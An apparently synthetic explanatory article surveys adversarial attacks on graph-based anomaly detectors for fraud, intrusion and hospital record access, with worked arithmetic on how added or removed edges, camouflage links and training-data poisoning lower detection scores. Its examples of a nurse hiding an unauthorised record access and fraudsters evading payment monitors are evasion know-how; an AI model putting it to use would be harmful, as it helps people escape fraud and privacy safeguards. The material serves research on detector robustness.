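# Adversarial attacks on graph-based anomaly detectors, and defences against them

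## What does a graph-based anomaly detector compute, and what can an attacker change?

A graph-based anomaly detector scores the members of a network, or the connections between them, by how far they depart from the normal pattern of connections. Payment companies use such detectors to find fraudulent accounts, and security teams use them to find intruders moving between computers. Researchers have also built them for hospitals, to pick out staff who open patient records without a work reason. All these detectors are vulnerable because the people they monitor make some of the connections themselves, and can add or drop a few to look normal. Research on adversarial attacks measures how much such changes help them evade detection.

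### Accounts and payments as a graph

Take five accounts. A, B and C have all paid one another, C has also paid D, and D has paid X, which a fraudster runs. The accounts are the nodes of a graph and the payments are its edges. A computer can store the graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 everywhere else:

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
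| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the fraudster makes one payment from X to A, two zeros become ones. Both change because this example ignores who paid whom. An attack on the graph's structure is a carefully chosen set of such flips.

The egonet of a node consists of the node, its neighbours and all edges among them. C's egonet contains four accounts and four edges, because A and B have also paid each other. X's contains two accounts and one edge. Nodes usually also have features, such as the account's age or the share of incoming money that leaves within an hour.

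An anomaly can be a node, an edge or a whole subgraph. X may be an anomalous node. A payment between accounts from two otherwise unconnected groups would be an anomalous edge. A fraud ring, whose accounts trade heavily among themselves, is an anomalous subgraph. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, considers this kind the hardest to detect because each member can look ordinary on its own. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, distinguish nodes whose features differ from those of all other nodes (global anomalies), nodes with strange connections (structural anomalies) and nodes whose features clash with those of their own community (community anomalies). An attacker who changes only edges can hide more than structural anomalies if the detector mixes features along the edges, as graph neural networks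 do.

### One step of neighbour averaging

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node by an embedding, a vector of numbers that it computes from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. One step, or layer, looks like this in its simplest form:

$$\mathbf{h}_v' = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \mathbf{h}_u\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_u$ is the current vector of node $u$ (initially its features), $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $\mathbf{W}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common choice for detectors, weights the terms a little differently. In the form given in *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2022), it divides each term by the square root of the product of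 the two nodes' link counts. A second layer repeats the operation on the new vectors, so an embedding then reflects accounts two payments away.

Suppose the only feature is the share of money that leaves within an hour, which is 0.9 for X and 0.1 for everyone else. Without $\mathbf{W}$ and $\sigma$, X's new value is the average of its own 0.9 and D's 0.1, which is 0.5. If X had also paid A and B, its new value would be 0.3.

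This averaging works well under homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be alike. Fraud often shows the opposite tendency, heterophily, because fraudsters connect to honest accounts, partly to disguise themselves. Bahi explains that averaging then erases the difference a detector needs. Some detectors therefore ignore neighbours that differ greatly from the node, while others use filters that preserve sharp differences between neighbours. Neither fix suits every graph. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Graph Anomaly Detection* that an item that is abnormal in a homophilic graph can be normal in a heterophilic one.

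### Five families of detector

Qiao and colleagues define the task as learning a function that gives abnormal items higher scores than normal ones. Many detectors instead give abnormal items lower scores, so an attacker has to know which convention a detector uses before trying to change a score.

The oldest family of detectors doesn't use a neural network. OddBall counts the nodes and edges in every egonet and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the two counts. In ordinary graphs, an egonet's edge count grows roughly as a power of its node count, with an exponent between 1 and 2. An egonet falls below the line if the neighbours have almost no links to each other (a near-star) and above it if nearly all of them are linked (a near-clique). The anomaly score rises with distance from the line in either direction.

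Reconstruction methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. The best-known example is DOMINANT, which *GCTAM* (2026) credits as the pioneer of the approach. It encodes the graph with a GCN, and two decoders rebuild the adjacency matrix and the features. Ma and colleagues give its score for node $i$ as

$$\text{score}(i) = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert \mathbf{a}_i - \hat{\mathbf{a}}_i\rVert + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i\rVert$$

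where $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the node's row in the adjacency matrix, $\mathbf{x}_i$ its features, the hats mark the rebuilt versions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two errors. A high score means that the node rebuilds badly, which is a sign that it does not fit the common pattern. DOMINANT is a popular object of study, but it is a poor stand-in for what a large bank could run. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GAD in the Wild*, tried it on a graph of 500,000 nodes, it exhausted the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

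A contrastive detector compares a node with its surroundings. *Graph Anomaly Detection with Graph Neural Networks* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods including CoLA, which trains a GCN on pairs of a node and a small subgraph. The subgraph is either the node's own neighbourhood or one from elsewhere. A normal node fits its own neighbourhood much better than another node's, so the anomaly score is high when that difference is small or reversed. ANEMONE also compares the node with individual neighbours.

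Supervised fraud classifiers learn from accounts that investigators have labelled. The classifier turns the final embedding into a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means probable fraud. Because fraud often makes up well under one percent of activity, a classifier could do well by calling everything legitimate, so training usually gives errors on fraudulent accounts a much larger weight. Labels are expensive, and according to *FoundAna* (2026), a detector trained on a fraud graph still needs retraining before it can work on a social network.

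The last family predicts links over time. The model estimates how plausible a connection is given past events, so a low score, rather than a high one, normally indicates an anomaly. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, built at the security company CrowdStrike for logs of cloud accounts and the resources they use. Events that resemble past ones score close to 1 and unfamiliar ones close to 0, so the low-scoring events go to an analyst, although the paper calls the number an anomaly score. Training also uses account–resource pairs that never occurred as examples of abnormal links, because few real examples exist. Other systems in this family, such as Euler, cut the stream of events into time windows and build one graph per window. In *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based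 Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhao and Hassan (2026) changed only the window length and found that average precision, a measure of ranking quality, varied by 38.3% on average.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and budget. Zhu and colleagues study two goals: getting chosen nodes past an unsupervised detector, and reducing the overall accuracy of a supervised one. *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studies a narrower goal, in which someone who works at a hospital wants to open one particular record unnoticed. The graph comes from a year of logs at a major hospital, with staff and patient visits as nodes and an edge for each time someone opens a record. The attacker hides the target access by adding covering edges, which means opening other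 records only to make that access look normal.

Threat models differ most in what the attacker can change. The normal attacker in the hospital study can only add accesses from their own login. Zhu and colleagues let the attacker insert or remove edges anywhere in the graph by tampering with the data as the analyst collects it. This assumes a far more capable attacker, so a result obtained this way is little evidence of what a single dishonest nurse could do.

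The attacker's budget is the number of edges or nodes they may add or remove. Many studies treat a small budget as proof that an attack is stealthy. Xu and colleagues object that even a few bizarre edges would attract attention, so they also require that the detector not flag any covering edge.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector and its data, a grey-box attacker knows part, and a black-box attacker knows neither the internals nor the data. Xu and colleagues always assume full knowledge of the model but vary knowledge of the logs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of such attacks, describes partial knowledge in this setting as the attacker's own patient visits plus whatever they observe of their colleagues'. For network intruders, Zhao and Hassan consider knowledge much harder to get than the ability to send messages. Anyone who controls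 a computer can send a few harmless-looking messages from it, but working out which ones will help requires the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score changes as each possible edge appears. Computing the gradient requires access to the model.

An attacker can poison a detector by changing its training data, or evade it after training by changing the data it scores. Xu and colleagues illustrate both with a paediatric nurse who wants to read an elderly woman's record. To evade the detector, she first opens the records of some pregnant women, which does not look suspicious, and gradually moves to older patients until the target no longer stands out. To poison it, she gets accesses by paediatric nurses to elderly women's records into the training logs, so that the detector will score the combination as normal. Similar contamination can happen by accident. Nandan and colleagues found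 that a burst of "access denied" errors during training would lead their model to score such errors as normal, and they had to lower the training targets for those events by hand.

How much poisoning and evasion differ depends on the detector. A transductive detector, such as OddBall, is fitted to the same graph it scores, so any edge the attacker adds affects both the fitting and the scoring. An inductive detector learns from earlier data and scores new data; in the hospital study, it trains on one week of logs and scores the next. To poison an inductive detector, an attacker must get the target past it on a later graph that contains none of the planted edges, which Xu and colleagues describe as usually the harder task. Two papers on "poisoning" can therefore address problems of quite different difficulty.

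The CrowdStrike model falls between the two settings. Its weights stay fixed after training, but it updates its memory of each account with every new event. An attacker's extra events would count as evasion under the definition above, though their effect could last well beyond the moment of scoring.

### Thresholds and measures of success

The detector raises an alert only when a score crosses a threshold. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real anomalies that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal items that it flags by mistake. *Detecting Lateral Movement in Enterprise Computer Networks with Unsupervised Graph AI* (2020) reported a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 0.9% for malicious logins. At those rates, if 100 logins in a million are malicious, the detector catches 85 of them and raises about 9,000 false alarms, so its precision,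 the share of alerts that are real, is below 1%.

Xu and colleagues set their threshold so that roughly 10% of legitimate accesses trigger an alert, which produces about 8,000 false alarms in an average week of about 82,000 accesses. No audit office could review them all, and a hospital that set its threshold to produce fewer alerts would miss more illegitimate accesses even without an adversarial attack. CrowdStrike's system raised far fewer alerts, about one an hour, but Nandan and colleagues could not estimate how many threats it missed.

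The choice of threshold can also be close to arbitrary. Euler and a similar system, Argus, set their thresholds using a random sample of training events. When Zhao and Hassan reran Euler with different random seeds on traffic from a campus network, its true-positive rate varied by up to 70.4 percentage points. Another detector, Pikachu, sets its threshold using labelled test data, which is unavailable in practice. When Zhao and Hassan fixed the threshold beforehand, the share of attack campaigns Pikachu detected in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory fell from 59.6% to zero.

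Two measures need no threshold because they depend only on the ranking. AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, is the probability that a random anomaly ranks as more suspicious than a random normal item; guessing gives 0.5. Average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall, is the mean of the precision values at each real anomaly in the ranked list. When anomalies are rare, AUC can stay high even if false alarms far outnumber correct detections, which is why Zhao and Hassan rely mainly on AP. A detector that ranks items fairly well may still catch no anomalies at a usable threshold. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, recall often dropped to zero when only 0.1% of nodes were anomalous.

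The attack success rate is the share of targets that escape detection after the attack, but papers differ in which targets they count. Zhao and Hassan count only targets that the detector flagged before the attack. Xu and colleagues count all targets, including the roughly 25% that their detector missed without any attack. If no missed target becomes detectable again, a success rate of 70% over all targets would mean that the attack hid 45 of every 75 targets the detector had caught, or 60%. However, Xu and colleagues are stricter in another respect, because they count the whole attempt as a failure if the detector flags even one covering edge.

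## How can a few edges lower an anomaly score?

A new edge changes the counts, averages or similarities from which a detector computes an anomaly score. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the detector's fitted line or trained weights stay fixed. If the detector refits to the altered graph, those change too, and the best edges are harder to find. Even without refitting, the same edge can hide an account from one type of detector and expose it to another.

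### Filling in a star

OddBall compares the number of edges in a node's egonet, $E_i$, with the number that its fitted line predicts from the node's $N_i$ neighbours. The line corresponds to a power law, $E = CN^{\theta}$, and Akoglu (2012), in *Mining and Modeling Real-world Networks*, found exponents from 1.10 to 1.66 in real networks such as emails and blogs. The full score is

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\max(E_i,\, CN_i^{\theta})}{\min(E_i,\, CN_i^{\theta})}\,\ln\left(|E_i - CN_i^{\theta}| + 1\right)$$

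The fraction is the larger of the actual and predicted edge counts divided by the smaller. The logarithm grows with the difference between the two counts. A node exactly on the line scores 0.

Suppose an account has paid 20 others, none of which have paid each other. Its egonet is a perfect star with $N = E = 20$. If the fitted law is $E = N^{1.3}$, it predicts about 49 edges, and the score is (49.1/20) × ln(30.1), or about 8.4. Here is what various additions would do:

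| Change to the star | N | E | Predicted E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 49.1 | 8.4 |
| 15 edges among the neighbours | 20 | 35 | 49.1 | 3.8 |
| 29 edges among the neighbours | 20 | 49 | 49.1 | 0.1 |
| 80 edges among the neighbours | 20 | 100 | 49.1 | 8.0 |
| One edge to a stranger | 21 | 21 | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| One edge to an account linked to all 20 neighbours | 21 | 41 | 52.3 | 3.2 |

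With 80 added edges, the star has passed the line and is becoming a near-clique. The last two rows matter more for a realistic attacker, who usually cannot make the neighbours pay each other. Paying a stranger only makes the star bigger, which raises the score. Paying a well-connected account adds 21 edges to the egonet at once, which lowers the score more than adding 15 edges among the neighbours.

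Removing edges can also lower the score. If the account had paid only ten of the 20, its score would be 4.8. In *BinarizedAttack*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested these attacks on a graph of votes among Wikipedia users. Adding edges cut one node's score from 6.05 to 0.69, deleting edges cut another's from 8.4 to 0.29, and doing both cut a third's from 5.34 to 0.42. They refitted OddBall after each attack, so part of the change may come from the line moving.

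A few edges are enough to make an egonet look ordinary only when the egonet is small. In emails from the energy company Enron, Akoglu found that the chief executive, Kenneth Lay, had more than 1,000 contacts who never emailed one another. The line fitted to that network predicts about 15,000 edges for an egonet with 1,000 neighbours, so a star of that size would need roughly 14,000 more edges to look ordinary.

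A node that reaches the line may still look anomalous, because Akoglu's complete detector adds a second score, the local outlier factor, which is high when a node's pair of counts is far from those of other nodes. The attack in *BinarizedAttack* targets only the distance from the line.

How hard it is to add an edge also depends on how the analyst builds the graph. *Needles in a haystack* (Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte, 2025) applies OddBall, including the second score, to trades that US company insiders reported between 2014 and 2024. Two insiders at the same company share an edge only if each has reported at least eight trades, their trades overlap in at least four different weeks, and the timing matches closely overall. Creating such an edge from scratch would therefore take weeks of coordinated trading.

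### Diluting an embedding

Suppose a graph neural network averages each node's value with those of its neighbours, and a simple classifier flags any node whose average exceeds 0.5. A node with a value of 0.9 and three neighbours at 0.8 has an average of (0.9 + 2.4)/4 = 0.825, so it is flagged. Adding edges from it to four nodes at 0.1 lowers the average to (3.3 + 0.4)/8, or about 0.46, so the classifier no longer flags the node even though its own value is still 0.9.

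More generally, let a node have $d$ neighbours and an average of $m$, let the threshold be $t$, and let each added neighbour have a value $a$ below $t$. The attacker then needs $k$ added edges, where

$$k > \frac{(d+1)(m-t)}{t-a}$$

In the example this is 4 × 0.325/0.4 = 3.25, so the attacker needs four edges. They would need two if the node had only one neighbour at 0.8, and 24 if it had 30. The scores of low-degree nodes move most because each new neighbour makes up a larger share of the average. The number of edges also grows with the margin, $m-t$, so a node that the detector barely flags takes fewer edges to hide.

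Experiments on citation networks mostly agree, although they involve classifying papers by subject rather than finding anomalies. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), attacks on the Cora citation network caused the model to misclassify papers with a single link almost 90% of the time on average, but it hardly ever misclassified papers with 14 or 15 links. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that the smallest number of edge changes needed to flip a prediction rose with the node's degree. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) found that both degree and margin matter.

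Low-degree nodes aren't always easy targets, though. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023), the median paper with only one link kept its predicted class through more than ten edge changes. That experiment used a weak attack, and better-chosen edges might have changed the class with fewer edits.

A GCN gives less weight to neighbours that have many links, which complicates the choice of neighbour. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) concludes from this that an added neighbour with few links influences the target more than one with many. If the target ends up with seven links, a new neighbour with no other links gets a weight of 1/√(8 × 2) = 0.25, while one with 99 links gets 1/√(8 × 100), or about 0.035. This seems to favour accounts created just for the attack.

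A second layer can reverse that advantage. Assume plain averaging again, with no other links for the three original neighbours. If the four added accounts are linked only to the target, the first layer raises each of them from 0.1 to 0.5, because they average with the target. After the second layer the target is at 0.63, and the detector still flags it. If each added account already has nine other neighbours at 0.1, it rises only to 0.17, and the target ends at 0.46. In this example, established honest accounts therefore hide the target better than new ones.

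With two layers, the attacker can lower the target's score without adding edges to the target itself. Linking each of the three original neighbours to four established accounts at 0.1 would bring the score down to 0.47, though this takes 12 edges instead of four. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) identified this dependence on other nodes as a core difficulty in proving that a prediction is safe, because it makes the number of possible attacks so large.

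Attention replaces fixed weights with weights that the network computes from the vectors of the two nodes each edge connects. Several fraud detectors use attention, including GEM, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a detector of anomalous accounts at the payment company Alipay. If attention gave each added neighbour a quarter of the weight of the others, four added edges would lower the one-layer average only to 0.68, and the attacker would need 14 edges to get below the threshold.

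The benefit of attention depends on the features. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (2022) proved that, for a family of random graphs, attention can reduce the harm from noisy edges enough to perform at least as well as the best linear classifier that ignores the graph. But the features have to show which neighbours don't belong. When *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) made the classes in a large citation network harder to tell apart by their features, the attention weights became nearly uniform and the model behaved like an ordinary GCN.

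Both of these works study random edges, which are easier to handle than edges chosen by an attacker. *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) also proves that attention has an advantage under random contamination, and treats robustness to an adversary as a separate, complementary question. An attacker who knows the attention weights can look for neighbours that receive high weights.

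### Changing what the detector rebuilds or compares

A reconstruction detector such as DOMINANT computes a probability $p$ for every possible edge from the embeddings of the two nodes it would connect. A missing edge adds $p^2$ to the squared error of the node's row in the adjacency matrix, and an existing edge adds $(1-p)^2$. Adding a missing edge with $p = 0.9$ therefore cuts its contribution from 0.81 to 0.01, while adding one with $p = 0.1$ raises it from 0.01 to 0.81. If the embeddings don't change, an attacker can lower this error by adding edges with high $p$ and removing edges with low $p$.

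Some detectors don't check every missing edge. *RAD* (2026) compares the existing edges with a sample of missing ones. It makes this comparison optional because the comparison may give too much weight to the sampled structure. If a likely but missing edge is not in the sample, it adds nothing to the error, so an attacker gains nothing directly by adding it.

In reality, the embeddings also change, which can work against the attacker. Suppose the feature decoder returns the averaged value. Before the attack, it rebuilds the node's 0.9 as 0.825, an error of 0.075. After the attacker adds the four edges that fooled the classifier, the decoder returns 0.46, and the error grows almost sixfold to 0.44.

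That doesn't necessarily make the target stand out, because the averaging affects its neighbours too. An honest account at 0.1 whose only link is to the target is now reconstructed as 0.5, an error of 0.40, so it looks about as odd as the target. In *Rethinking Contrastive Learning in Graph Anomaly Detection*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) identify this kind of smoothing as a weakness of reconstruction detectors in general, since it makes anomalous nodes less distinctive.

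Contrastive detectors avoid part of the problem. The one that Jin and colleagues built, CVGAD, computes a node's vector from its own features alone and masks those features in the surrounding subgraph. Added neighbours therefore can't dilute the node's own vector in this comparison. What they can change is the subgraph, and with it the score

$$\text{score}(i) = s_i^- - s_i^+$$

where $s_i^+$ is the node's similarity to its own subgraph and $s_i^-$ its similarity to one from elsewhere. A normal node scores close to −1, while an anomaly with similarities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores −0.10. If new edges bring in nodes that resemble the target and raise $s_i^+$ to 0.85, the score falls to −0.40. If they bring in honest accounts that look nothing like it and lower $s_i^+$ to 0.35, the score rises to +0.10.

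Against this detector, the attacker needs neighbours that resemble the target node, whereas the averaging classifier called for neighbours as different as possible. The node's degree still matters, because the detector picks the subgraph by a random walk that starts at the node and keeps returning to it, so a new neighbour is more likely to appear in the subgraph if the node has few others. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers often consider contrastive methods more robust than reconstruction when the graph is noisy. That robustness may not extend to edges an attacker has chosen to fool the detector.

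### Making a link look probable

An attacker facing a link predictor wants to raise the probability it assigns to an edge. Many link predictors reduce the match between two embeddings to a single value $s$ and convert it to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose a nurse's embedding is the average of the vectors of four records she has opened, and each of those vectors has a match of −2 with the record she wants to read. Her own match with that record is then also −2, which gives a probability of 0.12, well below a threshold of, say, 0.3.

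Now she opens two more records, each with a match of 3. Her match with the target becomes (−8 + 6)/6 = −0.33, and the probability rises to 0.42. The target access no longer triggers an alert, although neither the record nor the model has changed. One extra record would not have been enough, because it would have raised the probability only to 0.27. Opening more records with a match below −2 would have lowered the probability.

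The two covering edges must also escape detection, which is difficult because records that closely resemble the target will often look out of place for the same nurse.

### Camouflage, and when it backfires

The averaging example made detection easier than it usually is in fraud graphs, because the suspicious node started among neighbours much like itself. *Revisiting Graph-Based Fraud Detection in Sight of Heterophily and Spectrum* (2023) explains that anomalous nodes are so rare that they are surrounded by normal ones.

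Fraudsters also camouflage themselves deliberately. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) described how they post regular reviews or connect to reputable users, and *Dual-channel Heterophilic Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2025) still treats such links as a central problem.

If a detector averages an account's score with its neighbours' scores, a fraudster at 0.9 with one accomplice at 0.8 and one honest contact at 0.1 averages 0.60. Adding an edge to another honest contact at 0.1 lowers the average to 0.475, below the threshold. Injected edges exploit the same weakness as everyday camouflage, and in this example the existing honest contact had already lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.60, a larger drop than the injected edge causes.

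Some detectors discount neighbours that are unlike the node being scored. According to *CAMERA* (2026), GHRN removes the edges to those neighbours, and some unsupervised methods do the same using their own provisional labels. Choi, Kim and Whang consider these specialised detectors harder to attack than plain GNNs (*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, 2025). Bahi points out that even with camouflage, the dense links inside a fraud ring remain visible to a detector that doesn't average everything together.

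Camouflage can raise a fraudster's anomaly score on some detectors, such as one that scores the gap between a node and the average of its neighbours. The node from the averaging example, at 0.9 with three neighbours at 0.8, has a gap of only 0.1. Adding the four honest links that hid it from the classifier lowers its neighbours' average to 0.4 and widens the gap to 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of detector is in use could therefore raise the score by adding edges that would have lowered it on a different detector.

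## What happens when the attacker alters the graph the detector is fitted to?

When an analyst fits a detector to a graph that an attacker has altered, each false edge changes the target's own counts or embedding and also shifts the line or weights that the detector applies to every node. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) describes poisoning as more damaging than evasion. Whether that is true depends on which edges are present when the detector scores the graph. With OddBall, the false edges are still present at scoring, so poisoning can do everything evasion can. In the hospital study, the scored graph contained none of the planted edges, and poisoning mostly failed.

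### Choosing edges when the detector will refit

Zhu and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\mathbf{A}}\; L(\mathbf{A}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \text{Train}(\mathbf{A}), \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{A}_0 - \mathbf{A}\rVert_1 \le B$$

$\mathbf{A}_0$ is the adjacency matrix of the real graph, and $\mathbf{A}$ is that of the altered graph. Training on $\mathbf{A}$ produces the fitted parameters $\theta^*$, and the loss $L$ is low when the attack is working well. $B$ is the budget. The factor of one half appears because each flipped edge changes two entries of the matrix.

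The inner problem makes the outer one very slow to solve, because judging any set of changes properly means refitting the detector. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 node pairs, so there are more than $10^{95}$ ways to flip 20 of them.

For OddBall, the refit has an exact formula. The analyst fits the line $\ln E = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N$ by least squares, which gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}\beta_0\\ \beta_1\end{bmatrix} = (\mathbf{M}^T\mathbf{M})^{-1}\mathbf{M}^T \ln\mathbf{E}$$

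where each row of $\mathbf{M}$ holds a 1 and the logarithm of one node's neighbour count. The counts also come straight from the adjacency matrix:

$$N_i = \sum_j A_{ij}, \qquad E_i = N_i + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{A}^3)_{ii}$$

The $i$th diagonal entry of $\mathbf{A}^3$ counts the three-step walks from node $i$ back to itself, two for each pair of neighbours of $i$ that are linked to each other. Substituting these expressions into the objective gives a single function of $\mathbf{A}$, with no separate training step. Zhu and colleagues also simplify the objective to the squared difference between the actual and predicted edge counts, although they measure success with the full OddBall score.

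The refit matters more when there are many targets. Take the star with 20 neighbours, which scored 8.4 and needed 29 more edges to reach the line. Suppose the graph has 1,000 accounts, the logarithm of the neighbour count has a standard deviation of 1, and the star lies two standard deviations above the mean. Filling in one such star raises the line's prediction at that point only from 49.1 to 49.3 edges. Filling in 30 identical stars raises it to about 56, so each target would score 2.4 instead of 0.1. To reach the new line, each star would need about 38 extra edges. (These figures ignore what the edges do to the neighbours' own egonets.)

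A graph neural network has no exact formula for its trained weights, so Zhu and colleagues attack a simplified one. They take a two-layer GCN and remove the non-linear function between the layers, which leaves two rounds of averaging followed by a single set of weights. They then replace the usual classification loss with a squared error, for which the best weights are

$$\mathbf{W}^* = (\mathbf{H}^T\mathbf{D}\mathbf{H} + \xi\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{H}^T\mathbf{D}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \mathbf{H} = \tilde{\mathbf{A}}^2\mathbf{X}$$

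$\mathbf{X}$ holds the node features, $\tilde{\mathbf{A}}$ is the GCN's weighted adjacency matrix, and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the labels. The diagonal matrix $\mathbf{D}$ makes anomalies count for more in the fit because they are rare. The ridge penalty $\xi$ keeps the weights small and makes the inverse computable when there are more features than nodes, as in the Citeseer citation network, which has 3,703 features for 3,327 papers.

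Averaged over five random splits of the data, the AUC of the approximate formula's weights was within 0.02 of that of ordinary training on all three networks tested, although the two differed by 0.14 on one split. Without the weighting $\mathbf{D}$, the attack on the Cora citation network was clearly weaker.

### Three ways to search

With one level left, the attacker can compute a gradient for every pair of nodes. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an edge is either present or absent. Zhu and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with this mismatch.

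Greedy search flips the pair with the most promising gradient, recomputes the gradients and repeats until the budget runs out. It takes only one step per changed edge, but it never reverses a flip, so a poor early choice stays in the graph.

Continuous relaxation lets every entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker optimises until the values settle, then flips the $B$ pairs whose entries moved furthest. But the actual graph can't contain fractional edges, so a solution that relies on a hundred edges at 0.3 each may be useless once the attacker has to keep some and drop the rest.

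Zhu and colleagues' method, BinarizedAttack, gives each pair of nodes a value $\dot z$ between 0 and 1. In the forward pass, it flips every pair whose value is at least 0.5 and computes the loss on the resulting graph, which contains only whole edges. In the backward pass, it uses gradients to adjust the values as if they could vary smoothly. If a pair's value rises from 0.45 to 0.52, the next forward pass flips that pair, and the value can fall below 0.5 again later if the flip does not help. The idea comes from binarised neural networks, which save memory by restricting weights to +1 and −1.

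The budget enters as a penalty. For OddBall, the method minimises

$$\sum_{i \in T}\left(E_i - e^{\beta_0}N_i^{\beta_1}\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\dot z_{ij}$$

where $T$ is the set of targets. The second term pushes most values to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer flips. The attacker tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the best graph found for each number of flips. The search can therefore run for many more steps than there are edges in the budget.

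### How far the scores fell

In their 2021 experiments, Zhu and colleagues used two random graphs and samples from three real networks: Blogcatalog (links between bloggers), Wikivote (votes among Wikipedia users) and Bitcoin-Alpha (trust ratings among Bitcoin traders). Each graph had about 1,000 nodes and between 2,311 and 9,948 edges. They drew 10 or 30 targets at random from the 50 nodes with the highest OddBall scores, attacked them, and repeated this five times.

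BinarizedAttack and greedy search both cut the targets' total score by up to 90% while changing less than 2% of the edges for 10 targets and less than 5% for 30. That came to about four edges per target on Bitcoin-Alpha, five on Blogcatalog and nine on Wikivote. BinarizedAttack did best in every case, and its lead over greedy search tended to grow as more edge changes were allowed, reaching 13% in one test with 2.77% of edges changed. Continuous relaxation failed in several cases.

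These figures measure the fall in scores, and Zhu and colleagues do not report an attack success rate for OddBall. A 90% cut would lower a score of 8 to 0.8, probably below most detection thresholds, but a total can fall sharply even if some targets' scores barely change. In a separate test on Blogcatalog, they attacked ten nodes from each of three groups, with low, medium and high initial scores. The high-scoring nodes moved most towards the line, as expected when the objective squares each target's distance from it. The targets were simply nodes that OddBall rated as anomalous, with no evidence of wrongdoing.

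The threat model allows changes anywhere in the graph, but the attack mostly flipped pairs that included a target (94.7% of them on Bitcoin-Alpha). Restricting the search to such pairs doubled its speed on a larger network of 5,242 researchers but made the attack somewhat less effective. An attacker still needs to know the whole graph to choose the pairs.

### Attacks on graph neural networks need many more edges

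In the extended study, which appeared in a journal in 2025, Zhu and colleagues attacked the simplified GCN and then trained seven other detectors on the poisoned graphs. This is a black-box test as far as the detectors are concerned, although the attacker knows the whole graph. The goal was also different: to lower the detector's AUC over all test nodes, with no particular node to hide. The results on Cora were as follows:

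| Detector | AUC, no attack | 1–2% of edges changed | 10–15% | 20–25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with class weights | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Attention network with class weights | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| FdGars (app-review fraud) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| GEM (malicious payment accounts) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Player2vec (cybercriminals) | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
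| GraphSMOTE (synthetic extra anomalies) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| PAMFUL (adds pattern mining) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

No detector lost more than 0.06 at the 2% budget that nearly erased OddBall's scores for ten targets. Several did no better than guessing once the attacker changed more than 20% of the edges, but on Cora that means over 1,160 changes. Attention gave little protection. GraphSMOTE, which adds artificial anomalies to the training data, was the most robust.

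The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because lowering accuracy across all nodes is harder than hiding ten of them. The AUC figures are also noisy. Cora has 150 anomalies, all created by linking randomly chosen papers into cliques, and each test set contains only a tenth of the nodes. The AUC for each split therefore depends on about 15 anomalies, and the reported figures are averages over five splits.

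### Does an attack on OddBall carry over to other detectors?

An attacker may not know which detector the analyst uses. In the 2021 study, Zhu and colleagues therefore tested graphs poisoned against OddBall on two other detectors, GAL and ReFeX. GAL trains a graph neural network with a loss designed for rare anomalies. ReFeX starts each node's embedding with the node's degree and egonet counts, then repeatedly appends the sums and means of its neighbours' values.

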